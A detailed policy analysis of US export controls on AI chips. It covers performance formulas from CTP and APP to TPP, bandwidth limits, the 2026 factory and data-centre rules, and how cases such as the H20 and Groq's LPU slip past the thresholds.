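CTP ranked these machines badly. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) explained that it counted arithmetic on short numbers, which manufacturers had added to cheap microprocessors for multimedia. This overstated the scientific value of computers built from those microprocessors by up to a factor of two. The formula therefore captured too much cheap hardware, and it arguably underrated vector machines, the computers that mattered most. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's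 Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006), exporters sometimes needed a manufacturer's confidential design details to work out a score, and even then experts disagreed about the answer.

A committee of industry and government members devised a replacement, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP). The United States and Japan proposed it to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of some 40 countries that agree on common export control lists, and the group adopted it in December 2005. The formula adds up a computer's processors:

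APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

R is a processor's peak rate of 64-bit additions and multiplications, in trillions per second. W is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT), and the original limit was 0.75 WT for a whole computer.

The guide works through two Cray supercomputers. Each vector processor in the X1E did 16 operations per cycle at 1.13 gigahertz, and each ordinary AMD processor in the XT3 did 2 at 2.6 gigahertz:

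X1E: 1.13 × 16 ÷ 1,000 × 0.9 = 0.0163 WT per processor

XT3: 2.6 × 2 ÷ 1,000 × 0.3 = 0.00156 WT per processor

An X1E therefore exceeded the limit with 47 processors, which together did 0.85 trillion operations per second. An XT3 needed 481 processors to exceed it, and they did 2.5 trillion operations per second, about three times the X1E's rate.

The weights were rough estimates of how much of its peak speed each kind of machine delivered. In 2004 the Departments of Defense and Energy reviewed the government's computing needs and benchmark tests. Officials used this kind of evidence to choose 0.9 and 0.3. TPP has no such correction, so BIS could in principle add one for AI chips.

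A single weight for all GPUs would not work well. The H20 and H100 are both GPUs, but when each chip generates an answer for one user, the H20 uses about eight times as large a share of its rated speed. BIS could make the weight depend on memory bandwidth instead, but that would add a second measure, which BIS might as well state openly.

Processor categories are also hard to separate. APP defines a vector processor as having at least two vector units and at least eight registers (small stores for numbers in use) that hold at least 64 numbers each. A designer could have kept the lower weight for non-vector processors by including only seven such registers. Ordinary processors also gained vector instructions. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation, Removal of Foreign National Review Requirements* (2016), officials had to amend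 a related definition to distinguish short vectors from those in traditional supercomputers.

APP would be a poor guide to AI chips in any case, because AI now depends on the short-number arithmetic that officials removed from the formula in 2006. The A100 does 19.5 trillion 64-bit operations per second, and multiplying by 0.3 gives 5.85 WT. AMD (2026) lists almost as much, 5.391 WT, for its EPYC 9965, a central processing unit (CPU) for ordinary servers. But the A100 does 16-bit arithmetic sixteen times as fast as 64-bit, and APP leaves out the 16-bit speed. A chip with no 64-bit arithmetic scores zero, however good it is at running language models.

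Computers also kept getting faster, so governments had to keep raising the limit.

| In force in the United States | APP limit for a whole computer (WT) |
|---|---|
| April 2006 | 0.75 |
| June 2011 | 1.5 |
| July 2012 | 3.0 |
| After the 2013 Wassenaar meeting | 8.0 |
| September 2016 | 12.5 |
| By early 2023 | 29 |
| March 2023 | 70 |

The limit rose at least six times in 17 years, doubling about every 2.6 years on average. A single EPYC 9965 now scores seven times the 2006 limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) attributes the latest rise to large servers for banks, hospitals and other businesses, which were approaching 29 WT.

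### Several limits at once

A rule with several limits can require a licence when a chip reaches all of them or when it reaches any one. If a chip must reach all of them, adding a limit can only exempt more chips, because a chip below the new limit no longer needs a licence. Adding a limit can only make the rule cover more chips if reaching any one is enough.

The 2022 entry covered a chip only if it met every threshold, so the A800 avoided control by having slower links, even though it kept its full arithmetic speed. Officials looking for a replacement for CTP also considered formulas that included memory and interconnect bandwidth, but rejected them because the terms were hard to define or the calculation needed even more confidential data than CTP. That objection is weaker for AI chips, since Nvidia and AMD publish the bandwidth of their DRAM. It still applies to on-chip memory, which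 has several levels with different speeds.

BIS has since moved towards "any" rules. According to Intel, the April 2025 letters require a licence for a chip that reaches any one of three bandwidth figures. Under the January 2026 policy, a chip that reaches either the TPP limit or the DRAM limit is ineligible for case-by-case review.

An "any" rule can cover hardware that has little to do with AI. Broadcom's Tomahawk 5 directs traffic in data-centre networks and does not run AI models, but it moves 6,400 gigabytes per second in each direction, far above the 1,100 in the April 2025 letters. If BIS added the 1,100 limit to the control list for all integrated circuits, the rule would cover ordinary network equipment.

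Arithmetic limits alone have already affected some general-purpose processors. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, compared over 900 AI chip products, including licensable designs and complete circuit boards as well as single chips, with the 2023 limits. It found four CPUs that might need a full licence for export to China: three versions of Tachyum's Prodigy and Tesla's D1. Another 13, all Intel Xeon processors for data centres, appeared to qualify for a quicker procedure. The 900 products include GPUs and other accelerators, so these figures do not measure the share of CPUs affected.

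CSET thinks BIS probably did not mean to control CPUs. BIS lists them among the chips covered by its weaker entry, 3A991.p, but leaves them out of the equivalent list for 3A090. The CPUs reached the limits because designers had added circuits for multiplying matrices. These circuits let a server run a model without sending data to a separate AI chip, a step that takes time and makes the software harder to write.

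Some of these cases may not be over-capture. Tesla designed the D1 to train neural networks. Alibaba Cloud advertises Intel's Xeon CPUs as an alternative to dedicated AI chips, and the South Korean company Naver has moved some AI work from Nvidia's GPUs to Xeons. A Chinese company that runs models on CPUs can also keep more of its scarce AI chips for developing new models. But Intel earned 27 per cent of its 2023 revenue in China, and the controls encourage buyers there to switch to Chinese CPUs. Intel could probably avoid the limits by disabling the matrix circuits, much as it disabled a set of vector instructions on its 2021 desktop processors. The server would still do its ordinary work and lose little apart from AI speed.

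CPUs also show that a formula can be simple and still leave the score open to argument. Their makers rarely publish a figure for trillions of operations per second, so CSET calculated one by multiplying operations per core per cycle, the number of cores and the clock speed. Intel's Xeon Platinum 8592+ has 64 cores, and each can do 2,048 8-bit operations per cycle. Its base speed is 1.9 gigahertz, but all the cores can run at 2.9 when cooling allows:

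Base speed: 2,048 × 64 × 1.9 ÷ 1,000 × 8 = TPP of about 1,990

Boost speed: 2,048 × 64 × 2.9 ÷ 1,000 × 8 = TPP of about 3,040

The processor's silicon measures about 1,500 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 1.3 at the base speed and 2.0 at the boost speed. 3A090 covers the processor only if its performance is calculated at the boost speed. BIS requires the theoretical maximum, which suggests using the higher figure, and CSET used the all-core boost speed where it could find one. But CSET asked BIS for explicit guidance, because a factory or exporter might reasonably choose a different speed.

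BIS could catch fewer chips unintentionally by combining the two kinds of rule. A chip might need a licence if it has a TPP of at least 1,600 and reaches any one of several bandwidth limits. The minimum TPP would exclude network chips and many CPUs while still covering the H20, but it would also give designers another published threshold to stay below.

### Measured speed

Gupta and Reddie want BIS to look at how chips perform on particular kinds of model. They recommend following the results of MLPerf, a family of standard tests in which companies report how fast their hardware trains or runs reference models. They say earlier rounds showed that Chinese cloud companies were getting leading results with American accelerators. They also suggest that the government require companies to submit competitive entries before getting an export licence.

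Measuring speed would address the H20 directly, because a test with one user would show that it generates answers faster than the H100. But the proposal as written would not have produced that test, because the H20 originally needed no licence and Nvidia would not have had to submit an entry. To find gaps in the limits, BIS would have to require results for chips that fall below them, which would mean collecting results from many companies that now have no reason to contact it.

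Companies currently tune their MLPerf entries to be as fast as possible because customers compare them. If a fast result meant losing the Chinese market, a company would have reason to submit a slow one. Gupta and Reddie ask for "competitive" entries, but to judge that, an official would need to know how fast the chip could run with better software. OpenAI's engineers did not know this about their own chip, since its output more than doubled at some settings in under two weeks. A chip could pass the test and ship, then exceed the limit after a software update.

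Testing chips on reference models is also difficult because a company can submit results only for models its chip can run, and Taalas's HC1 runs only Llama 3.1 8B. If the test used that model, the HC1 would have one of the fastest results. If Taalas changed two metal layers to build in a different model, the chip could not run the test, although nearly all its silicon would be the same. The reference models would also have to be updated as the field changes. A chip designed for state-space models might do badly on a set of transformers and become important only if developers switched architectures.

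Exporters would also lose some certainty. According to BIS's guide to APP, a rating must be "easy to complete, independent of software, subject to governmental audit" and must give a single number for each computer. A speed test on a real model depends on software by definition. Designers also have to know what the rules will allow two or more years before they have a chip to test, and they can calculate TPP from the design.

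Roofline analysis avoids most of these problems because it uses rated figures. Gupta and Reddie propose it, along with utilisation (the share of rated speed that a chip delivers), as a way to justify the limits. BIS could choose several workloads, calculate the highest speed a chip could reach on each, and require a licence if any result is too high. This would be very close to an "any" rule on arithmetic and memory bandwidth, because those two figures determine the result.

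The calculation would at least give BIS a reason for each number. Suppose BIS decided to control any chip that could write the answers of the 70-billion-weight model at 30 tokens per second for one user. At 8 bits, the chip would have to read 70 gigabytes for each token:

30 × 70 = 2,100 gigabytes per second

By the same method, the limit of 1,400 in the April 2025 letters corresponds to 20 tokens per second, and the January 2026 limit of 6,500 corresponds to about 93. BIS has not published such reasoning for either limit.

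Utilisation is less suitable as a limit, because it changes with the software and the number of users, but officials can use it as evidence when choosing one. The 2006 reform is a precedent, since the government used benchmark evidence to pick the weights but never required exporters to run a benchmark to classify a computer.

### What the laboratories test

Since January 2026, an exporter using case-by-case review has had to send the Bureau of Industry and Security a certificate from an independent laboratory before the chips leave the country. The laboratory confirms that the chip's TPP, total DRAM bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, and in-package DRAM capacity are no higher than the exporter stated.

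These tests check a chip's specifications but do not require the laboratory to run a model. They also leave out on-chip memory bandwidth, which matters most for the Groq 3 LPU. They apply only to chips whose exporters are seeking a licence, so they cannot identify an unusually useful chip that doesn't need one.

Physical measurements make it harder to misstate a figure, which is a risk when a limit depends on a manufacturer's claims. In *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo Misfires* (Welch and Schneider, 2024), the analyst Dylan Patel gave an example from memory manufacturing. The 2022 controls covered DRAM processes at 18 nanometres or below. According to Patel, the Chinese company CXMT relabelled its 17-nanometre process as 18.5. BIS later added physical measurements to the controls, including the size of a memory cell.

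A laboratory could run reference models on the same samples, and the January rule already created a procedure for choosing the laboratories and reporting to BIS. One fast run shows that a chip exceeds a limit, but proving that a chip is slow would be much harder than checking its specifications, because a slow run may only mean that the laboratory had poor software.

### Revising the limits on a schedule

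Gupta and Reddie recommend updating the limits every two years and reconsidering the measures themselves every five, with a panel of experts from universities and industry. A separate standing committee would help BIS assess companies that apply for licences.

BIS has not followed this pattern. It issued its first AI chip limits in October 2022 and replaced both the measures and the limits a year later, much sooner than the proposed schedule would have required. It has not changed the TPP and density limits in 3A090 in the three years since, though it has changed other parts of the controls several times. A two-year review of those limits would have been due in late 2025.

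Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Welch and Schneider that Chinese buyers and their suppliers look for gaps continuously, while the US government "manages only one update per year". He attributed the delay to negotiations among several US departments, American companies and allied governments, which produced over 200 pages of rules in December 2024. Schneider disagreed that all of this negotiation was necessary, arguing that the United States could apply its rules to foreign companies without their governments' consent because those companies use American technology.

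The law allows BIS to act quickly. The January 2026 rule took effect on the day it was published, with no earlier draft for public comment. Changes to supercomputer limits have taken longer because they need international agreement and, under a 1997 law, a report to Congress 60 days in advance. Wassenaar members agreed on the first APP increase in December 2009, but BIS's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers* (2011) did not bring it into force until June 2011. BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2012) brought the next increase into force seven months after members agreed on it. The rise to 70 WT took 15 months.

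Those revisions were also easier to make because they were meant to release computers that had become ordinary, which industry had every reason to support. Closing a gap in the AI limits is harder because it restricts products that companies already sell. If BIS had raised the main TPP limit since late 2023 at the average pace of the APP limit, it would now be about 11,000, above the Groq 3 LPU's TPP of about 9,840. A schedule therefore helps only if reviewers look for useful chips that the limits miss as well as harmless chips that they cover.

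Two years is about the right interval between revisions for a new chip. Design takes 18 to 24 months and a first production run takes about six more, so a company that started just after one revision would face the next before it sold anything. This would discourage a design whose only advantage was a gap in the rules. Nvidia, however, needed much less time to cut down a chip it already made, and reports of its new products for China appeared before the end of 2023. A two-year cycle could have left the H20 on sale until late 2025, several months longer than it lasted.

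Buyers who know the date in advance can also stock up before it. Allen said that Chinese chipmakers, expecting further controls, had bought three to five years' worth of manufacturing equipment. BIS could limit stockpiling by announcing when it will review the rules but not when a change will take effect.

The expert committee would be less novel, because the group that devised APP, the Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee, was already a standing body of industry and government members under the Commerce Department. Gupta and Reddie would add academics and a timetable. Academics could be a useful check on the industry members, who help write limits on products their own companies sell.

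### Three rules applied to five chips

The table compares the current entry with three possible replacements. Their limits are illustrative:

- **Both limits:** a chip needs a licence if it has a TPP of at least 4,800 and DRAM bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes per second.
- **Any limit:** a chip needs a licence if it meets any current test in 3A090, has DRAM bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes per second, or has on-chip memory bandwidth of at least 50,000.
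- **Timed test:** a chip needs a licence if, on its own, it writes the 70-billion-weight model's answers at 30 tokens per second or more for one user.

"Caught" means that the chip would need a licence for China under the rule.

| Chip | 3A090 today | Both limits | Any limit | Timed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | caught | caught | caught | caught |
| Nvidia H20 | missed | missed | caught | caught |
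| Cerebras WSE-2 | caught | missed | caught | missed |
| Groq 3 LPU | caught | missed | caught | missed |
| Taalas HC1 (hard-wired) | uncertain | missed | uncertain | missed |

Requiring both limits would be worse than the current entry. It would still miss the H20, and it would stop covering the WSE-2 and the LPU because neither relies on fast DRAM.

The timed test catches the H20, which needs only about half its theoretical speed to reach 30 tokens per second. It misses the WSE-2, because the model does not fit on one wafer and streaming the weights from outside would limit it to about 2 tokens per second. It also misses the LPU, which cannot hold the model on one chip, and the HC1, which cannot load it. If BIS tested chips in groups, 140 LPUs would reach about 1,900 tokens per second, but two of Nvidia's RTX 6000Ds would also pass 30, as would a large enough group of weaker chips. If BIS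 then divided the result by the number of chips, each LPU would score only about 14 tokens per second, and the test would miss it again.

The "any" rule does best on these five chips, but not because of its on-chip limit. The DRAM limit catches the H20, and TPP already catches the WSE-2 and the LPU. For the HC1, the on-chip limit only adds another uncertainty. At 17,000 tokens per second, the chip uses its 8 billion weights at a rate of at least 51,000 gigabytes per second, just over the limit. But Taalas says the transistor that stores a weight also does the multiplication, so the company could argue that the weights never move and there is no bandwidth to count.

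The on-chip limit would also cover large server CPUs, because every modern processor has a small, very fast memory beside each core. The EPYC 9965 has 192 cores, and each can read 128 bytes per cycle from this memory. At the base speed of 2.25 gigahertz, the total is about 55,000 gigabytes per second. By a similar count, the H200 reaches about 33,000, so the measure would rank an ordinary server processor above one of Nvidia's leading AI chips. The 128-core EPYC 9755 would exceed the limit at its boost speed but not at its base speed. If BIS lowered the limit to 6,500 to match its January limit for DRAM, even a 16-core server CPU could exceed it.

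The limit would be most useful against the slower LPU described earlier, which has a TPP just under 2,400 and falls outside 3A090. BIS could cover this LPU but not the EPYC 9965 by applying the on-chip limit only to chips with a TPP of at least 1,600. AMD's figures imply a TPP of about 1,150 for the EPYC 9965. A designer could respond by cutting the LPU's TPP to just under 1,600. That would reduce its speed for a single user by about a third, but 140 of these LPUs could still generate roughly 1,300 tokens per second, compared with 57 for an H20.

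## Controls that do not rest on a chip's rated performance

A designer can reduce the Groq LPU's rated performance to just below any threshold BIS publishes and keep much of its speed. Other US controls instead restrict the factory, the memory, the buyer, the quantity sold or the data centre that uses the chips. The broadest now requires foreign factories to get a licence before supplying most Chinese companies with any advanced chip, whatever its design. But it hardly affects Nvidia, so it would not have stopped the H20.

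### The presumption for chip factories

Companies such as TSMC make chips that others design and depend on the designer to tell them what a chip can do. In October 2024, Reuters reported that TSMC had stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, because a chip it had made for Sophgo matched one inside a Huawei AI processor.

In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security shifted the burden of proof through a note to ECCN 3A090. A factory or packaging firm must now presume that an advanced logic chip falls under 3A090.a and is meant for data centres. A chip counts as advanced if it is made with a 16/14-nanometre or finer process, or with any process that uses non-planar transistors. Because of the data-centre presumption, the factory cannot rely on the usual exemption for phone and games chips.

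BIS originally gave factories three ways to overcome the presumption:

- A designer that BIS has approved or authorised states the chip's TPP and performance density. Authorised designers have their headquarters in Taiwan or certain partner countries, have no parent in an arms-embargoed country and let the factory report on them to BIS.
- The factory packages the chip outside the embargoed countries and attests that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
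- A packaging firm on BIS's approved list attests to the same count.

A chip without high-bandwidth memory may have up to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The text leaves out 2028, probably by mistake. The factory can calculate the count by multiplying the chip's area by the number of transistors its process fits into a square millimetre. In borderline cases, it can count the transistors from the design file.

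A transistor count includes memory and control circuits, so it catches chips that TPP misses. Each bit of ordinary SRAM takes six transistors, and the LPU has 500 megabytes:

500 million bytes × 8 bits × 6 transistors = 24 billion transistors

That leaves only 6 billion transistors for everything else on a very large die, so the LPU almost certainly fails, and switching off its arithmetic would not change that. Taalas's HC1 has 53 billion transistors and fails whatever bit length BIS uses to score it.

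The transistor count was a weaker control on small chips with fast external memory. At the H100's transistor density, a 300-square-millimetre die has about 29.5 billion transistors. If its TPP is 1,500, it falls outside 3A090, which sets no performance density limit below a TPP of 1,600. BIS did not forbid high-bandwidth memory on chips with fewer than 30 billion transistors, so a Chinese company could in principle have given such a chip as much memory bandwidth as the H20. The chip would then have generated answers for a single user about as fast as the H20.

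### How the November 2026 rule narrowed the exceptions

BIS has now closed both counting routes to many designers. 이 (2026) reported in South Korea's Electronic Times, in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, that the change applies to any designer located in China, Russia or another country in groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, or in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, and to any designer whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. The aim is to stop Chinese investors from setting up front companies in South-East Asia and ordering AI chips in pieces small enough to pass the count. 이 adds that the counting routes mainly served small design firms that had not obtained approved status.

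A Chinese designer therefore needs either BIS's approval or a licence. The approved list includes Nvidia, AMD and Apple but no mainland Chinese company, according to the Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report. Under the January 2026 licensing policy, a chip going from Taiwan to China faces a presumption of denial.

Two unnamed people told Reuters that TSMC had ordered affected work at 16 nanometres and below to stop unless the customer obtains a licence. Chinese designers can generally still use 28- and 40-nanometre processes if their chips have no high-bandwidth memory and don't need advanced packaging. TSMC also wants more information about its customers' owners, packaging firms and shipping routes, including for orders through subsidiaries in Europe or Japan. The company said only that it would comply with the new rules. Another source said that some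 Chinese AI chip designers were still using TSMC's 7-nanometre process until the rule took effect on 19 November.

For these designers, the presumption covers every kind of specialised chip, regardless of architecture or TPP. But Nvidia can still overcome the presumption for a cut-down LPU by stating the chip's TPP, so the decision again depends on TPP. The presumption also does little about chips made in China, and it doesn't cover chips made on older processes, where SRAM takes up several times as much space.

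### High-bandwidth memory

A separate control, 3A090.c, restricts high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese companies need for their own GPUs and similar processors. It applies to the memory itself, so a chip's low TPP does not help a designer who wants to buy stacks from abroad. The limit is 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. Each of the H200's six stacks supplies about 800 gigabytes per second and measures roughly 120 square millimetres, which works out to nearly 7, more than three times the limit.

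The Bureau of Industry and Security defines high-bandwidth memory in terms of DRAM, so the limit in 3A090.c on bandwidth per square millimetre does not apply to the LPU's SRAM. The LPU reads that SRAM at 150,000 gigabytes per second from a die of about 800 square millimetres, or nearly 190 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre. A separate SRAM chip with no processor on it would also fall outside 3A090.c. The HC1's permanent weights are not DRAM either. Graphics memory is DRAM, but it typically delivers less than 1 gigabyte per second for each square millimetre, which is below the limit.

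Export limits on high-bandwidth memory also don't apply when the memory is attached to a working processor with low total processing performance (TPP), as in the H20. BIS still restricts the memory if the attached logic chip only manages it.

### Letters to individual companies

BIS can also write to a company and require a licence for a particular product, buyer or use. It usually does this when publishing a rule would take too long. Nvidia disclosed that BIS had restricted its A100 and H100 by letter in late August 2022, about six weeks before the first public limits. In November 2024, Reuters reported that BIS had told TSMC by letter to stop making certain advanced AI chips for Chinese customers, two months before BIS published the presumption for factories.

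BIS can base a letter on any property of a chip, so it can restrict hardware that the published score misses. In its April 2025 letters, it used bandwidth to restrict the H20. It could immediately write one based on SRAM bandwidth, without deciding how the limit should apply to every server processor.

However, the letter binds only the company that receives it. BIS has to know about a chip before it can send a letter, and it may not have noticed a startup that has never sold to China. Competitors also may not know which products BIS has restricted. Letters therefore work better in a market with a few large suppliers than in one with many new designers.

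### Named buyers and forbidden uses

The Entity List names organisations that need a licence to receive some or all products under US jurisdiction. If a listing covers all of these products, even ordinary office computers, the buyer cannot lawfully get an LPU, an H20 or a 1-bit chip without a licence. BIS also restricts military, nuclear, missile and supercomputer uses, and the products covered depend on the use.

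These controls do not cover buyers that BIS has not listed, and listed organisations can buy through others. *Whack-a-Chip* describes Chinese companies buying through unlisted subsidiaries. In September 2025, BIS extended its controls to companies at least half owned by listed organisations, but it soon suspended the change. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) set the suspension to end on 9 November 2026. Unless BIS has extended the suspension, exporters again have to trace who owns each buyer.

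A listing can also have limits. In November 2026 the Commerce Department listed the cloud company Megaspeed and six affiliates over concerns that they had diverted AI chips to China. The company may still be able to buy less powerful hardware, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* (Shilov, 2026). If so, the department has added a performance limit to a control that did not need one.

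### The volume cap

An exporter that wants case-by-case review for China must keep its sales there to no more than half of its sales to American users. The Bureau of Industry and Security measures this limit in shipments in its summary of the rule, but in aggregate total processing performance (TPP) in the regulation. Both measures give the same result for a single product. The total for American users covers the period from the first commercial delivery to the date of the application.

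If Nvidia had shipped 100,000 LPUs to American users, it could apply to send up to 50,000 to China, enough to hold 357 copies of the 70-billion-weight model. The same number of H200s could hold at least 50,000 copies. The cap limits China's purchases of a product relative to American ones, but it does not measure how much AI work the exported chips can do.

The cap sets a chip's allowance for China at half of its American sales, so a chip designed for China and sold nowhere else would have an allowance of zero and could not qualify for case-by-case review. The cap does not apply to chips that need no licence, and each new product gets a separate allowance.

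Other conditions of the January rule concern how buyers use the chips. If a Chinese buyer rents them out, the exporter must verify that users will not share model weights trained on the chips with anyone not covered by the application unless BIS permits it. This may restrict a buyer of H200s, but it has almost no effect on an LPU buyer, who would use the chips to run models trained elsewhere.

### The limit on data centres

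Chinese companies can also rent chips they cannot buy. *Whack-a-Chip* cites a Financial Times report that two blacklisted companies, iFlytek and SenseTime, used A100s through a cloud service called AI-Galaxy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule therefore requires a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that a data centre will use them to provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another embargoed country. The bureau reviews applications case by case.

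Morrison Foerster give the limit as an aggregate TPP of 12,000,000, at one data centre or across several that share work as a single system. The number of chips below the limit is:

H200: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757 chips

Groq 3 LPU: 12,000,000 ÷ 9,840 = about 1,219 chips

Both installations use almost the entire allowance, but they are useful for different things.

| | 757 H200s | 1,219 LPUs |
|---|---|---|
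| Memory for weights and records | 107 terabytes | 0.6 terabytes |
| Total bandwidth of that memory | 3.6 petabytes per second | 183 petabytes per second |
| Copies of the 70-billion-weight model | at least 757 | 8 |
| Highest speed for one user | about 69 tokens per second | about 1,900 tokens per second |

The LPUs have about 50 times the bandwidth of the H200s, which have about 175 times the memory. The H200 speed assumes that each copy of the model runs on one chip, and splitting a copy across several chips would raise it. A company that needs a few very fast answers gets much more from its 12,000,000 TPP points by renting LPUs, while one that serves thousands of people would choose H200s. BIS now applies TPP to whole data centres instead of single chips, but the measure still does not account for memory.

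The aggregate limit covers only processors in entry 3A090, computers in the related entry 4A090 and other products that contain 3A090 chips. A data centre could therefore provide a Chinese customer with 100,000 H20s, whose combined TPP of about 237 million is nearly 20 times the limit, without needing a licence under this provision. The same would apply to any number of LPUs, each with a TPP just under 1,600. The April 2025 letters or a named-buyer control might still stop the chips from reaching a particular company.

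The limit is fairly strict for training, though not prohibitive. At 40 per cent of their rated 16-bit speed, 757 H200s could do the 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations needed to train a model like Tencent's Hunyuan-Large in about 135 days. A much larger model needs many more chips working closely together, and spreading them over linked sites does not avoid the limit. Inference is easier to divide. A company could rent 700 H200s from each of ten unrelated operators and use each group to handle separate requests or generate separate training samples.

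BIS also exempts commercial recommender systems, the models that choose products or videos for shoppers and social media users. This exemption depends on what the chip is used for rather than on the chip itself. But an operator can run a recommender and a language model on the same GPUs, so someone would have to check what a customer runs after the licence question is settled.

### Hardware that reports or restricts its use

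A chip could help with these checks by reporting where it is. Each chip would hold a secret key that its owner cannot read. A trusted server would send the chip a random number, which the chip would sign with its key and send back. The signature proves which chip answered, and the delay limits how far away it can be. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal cannot have travelled more than about 1,000 kilometres each way through optical fibre. Using several servers in different places can narrow down the location.

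Checking a chip's location works for any architecture, because the check does not depend on how the chip calculates. It would help against smuggling, but it would not show who is renting a chip in Malaysia. More ambitious designs would record how much work a chip has done, keep it out of clusters above a certain size, or disable it unless the owner renewed a digital licence. Aarne and Petrie's security processor could support these rules.

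Location checks are the closest to being ready for use. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built optional software that lets customers monitor where their chips are. Restrictions that an owner cannot remove are much harder to build. *Whack-a-Chip* gives the example of the RTX 4090. Nvidia's drivers prevented these GPUs from exchanging data directly, but in June 2024 the startup Tiny Corp. released modified drivers that removed the restriction. A government would therefore need locks built into the silicon and protection against tampering, which would take years to reach customers with normal design times. Neither mechanism would affect chips already in China that lack it.

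The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make location checks compulsory for chips in 3A090 and related entries, so it too would leave out the H20 and a sufficiently slow LPU. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would give BIS explicit authority over rented computing power. The defence act that lawmakers finished in December 2025 left out the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority. The Washington Sun reported on 3 December 2026 that Congress was weighing stricter chip controls in its next defence bill.

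### The cost to ordinary chips

The presumption for factories catches many products that have little to do with AI. A leading phone processor, such as Apple's A17 Pro, has about 19 billion transistors. Until November, a similar Chinese design could pass the 30-billion-transistor test, but the factory making it now needs a licence. *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026) reports that the change threatens chips for phones, televisions and cars, some made on ten-year-old processes. *TSMC and Samsung Pause Chip Shipments to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Samsung has also paused some deliveries, and that Nikkei Asia found TSMC was holding back shipments to several non-Chinese designers while it checked whether it could proceed.

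This restricts a large number of products that the rule was not meant to cover. BIS can reply that a factory cannot reliably tell a phone chip from part of an AI system by its design, and that front companies had exploited the exceptions. It can also approve more designers or grant licences for harmless products. It is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027.

BIS could reduce the damage by restoring the transistor-count limit at a lower level. If the rule allowed chips with up to 10 billion transistors and no high-bandwidth memory, many car and television chips would pass, but advanced phone chips would still be caught. A chip within that limit could hold at most 208 megabytes of SRAM, even if it contained nothing else, so the 70-billion-weight model would need at least 336 chips. A determined company could still build such a system, but it would be much harder than building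 an ordinary GPU cluster.

### Legal and practical limits

The data-centre rule departs from BIS's long-standing view that providing computing power over a network is not subject to its export rules. BIS stated that view in a 2009 advisory opinion and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. BIS now gets around part of this limit by regulating the supply of the chips when the supplier knows how the data centre will use them.

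The legal argument is harder to make for chips that left the United States years ago. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, an operator may need a licence because it takes on a Chinese customer, even if the chips never move and the operator had no part in exporting them. Data centres that already exceeded the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The firm calls some of BIS's assertions about earlier arrangements contestable. A court could uphold the rule for new exports but reject its application to old ones. The Remote Access Security Act would reduce that risk.

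Even long-standing rules can be unclear. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) says an 18-month enforcement gap may have allowed Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that the companies' foreign subsidiaries needed licences, but Trump administration officials disputed that there had been a gap.

Enforcement also takes staff. BIS expected the January 2025 version of the factory rule to bring 375 more licence applications a year, an estimate made before it closed the counting routes to whole countries. The data-centre limit takes more work to enforce, because a cloud customer can double its use in an afternoon and may rent through an intermediary. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National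 Security Council wrote the rule, but BIS has to administer it.

The factory rule is easier to enforce because few companies outside China can make advanced chips. TSMC acted within a day or so of the rule taking effect, and it has far more to lose from breaking US law than from turning away some Chinese orders. BIS has no comparable point of control over data centres. It relies on suppliers to investigate their customers, and it has threatened import restrictions and tighter export controls against countries that tolerate evasion.

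### The case against relying on hardware controls

Gupta, Walker and Reddie argue in *Whack-a-Chip* that changing the limits cannot solve the underlying problem. Chinese companies stockpile chips before restrictions begin, buy them through intermediaries or rent them abroad. Better software also lets them do more with the hardware they have. *Whack-a-Chip* notes that American universities have long used similar methods because they too cannot get enough of the best chips.

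Some of its evidence is weaker than it looks. For example, training with 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers can be up to 2.5 times as fast on an A100, but BIS already scores the A100 by its 16-bit speed, so the gain does not help a company get around the TPP limit. American developers can also use the same methods on better chips.

The other routes show that Chinese companies can get around the controls, but not that the controls achieve nothing. Judging their effect would require an estimate of how many chips these companies would have bought without restrictions, which the paper does not provide. Smuggled chips cost more and come without the manufacturer's support, stockpiles age, and the November rule makes large-scale renting harder. Beijing's decision in 2026 to admit some H200s for training suggests that the shortage was real.

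The paper's argument is stronger for inference. A company can run a trained model on uncontrolled chips, divide the work among small data centres and improve the software after buying the hardware. Most controls that do not depend on a chip's rated performance were designed to keep large quantities of advanced hardware away from Chinese companies. They do much less to stop a company from running a model it already has.
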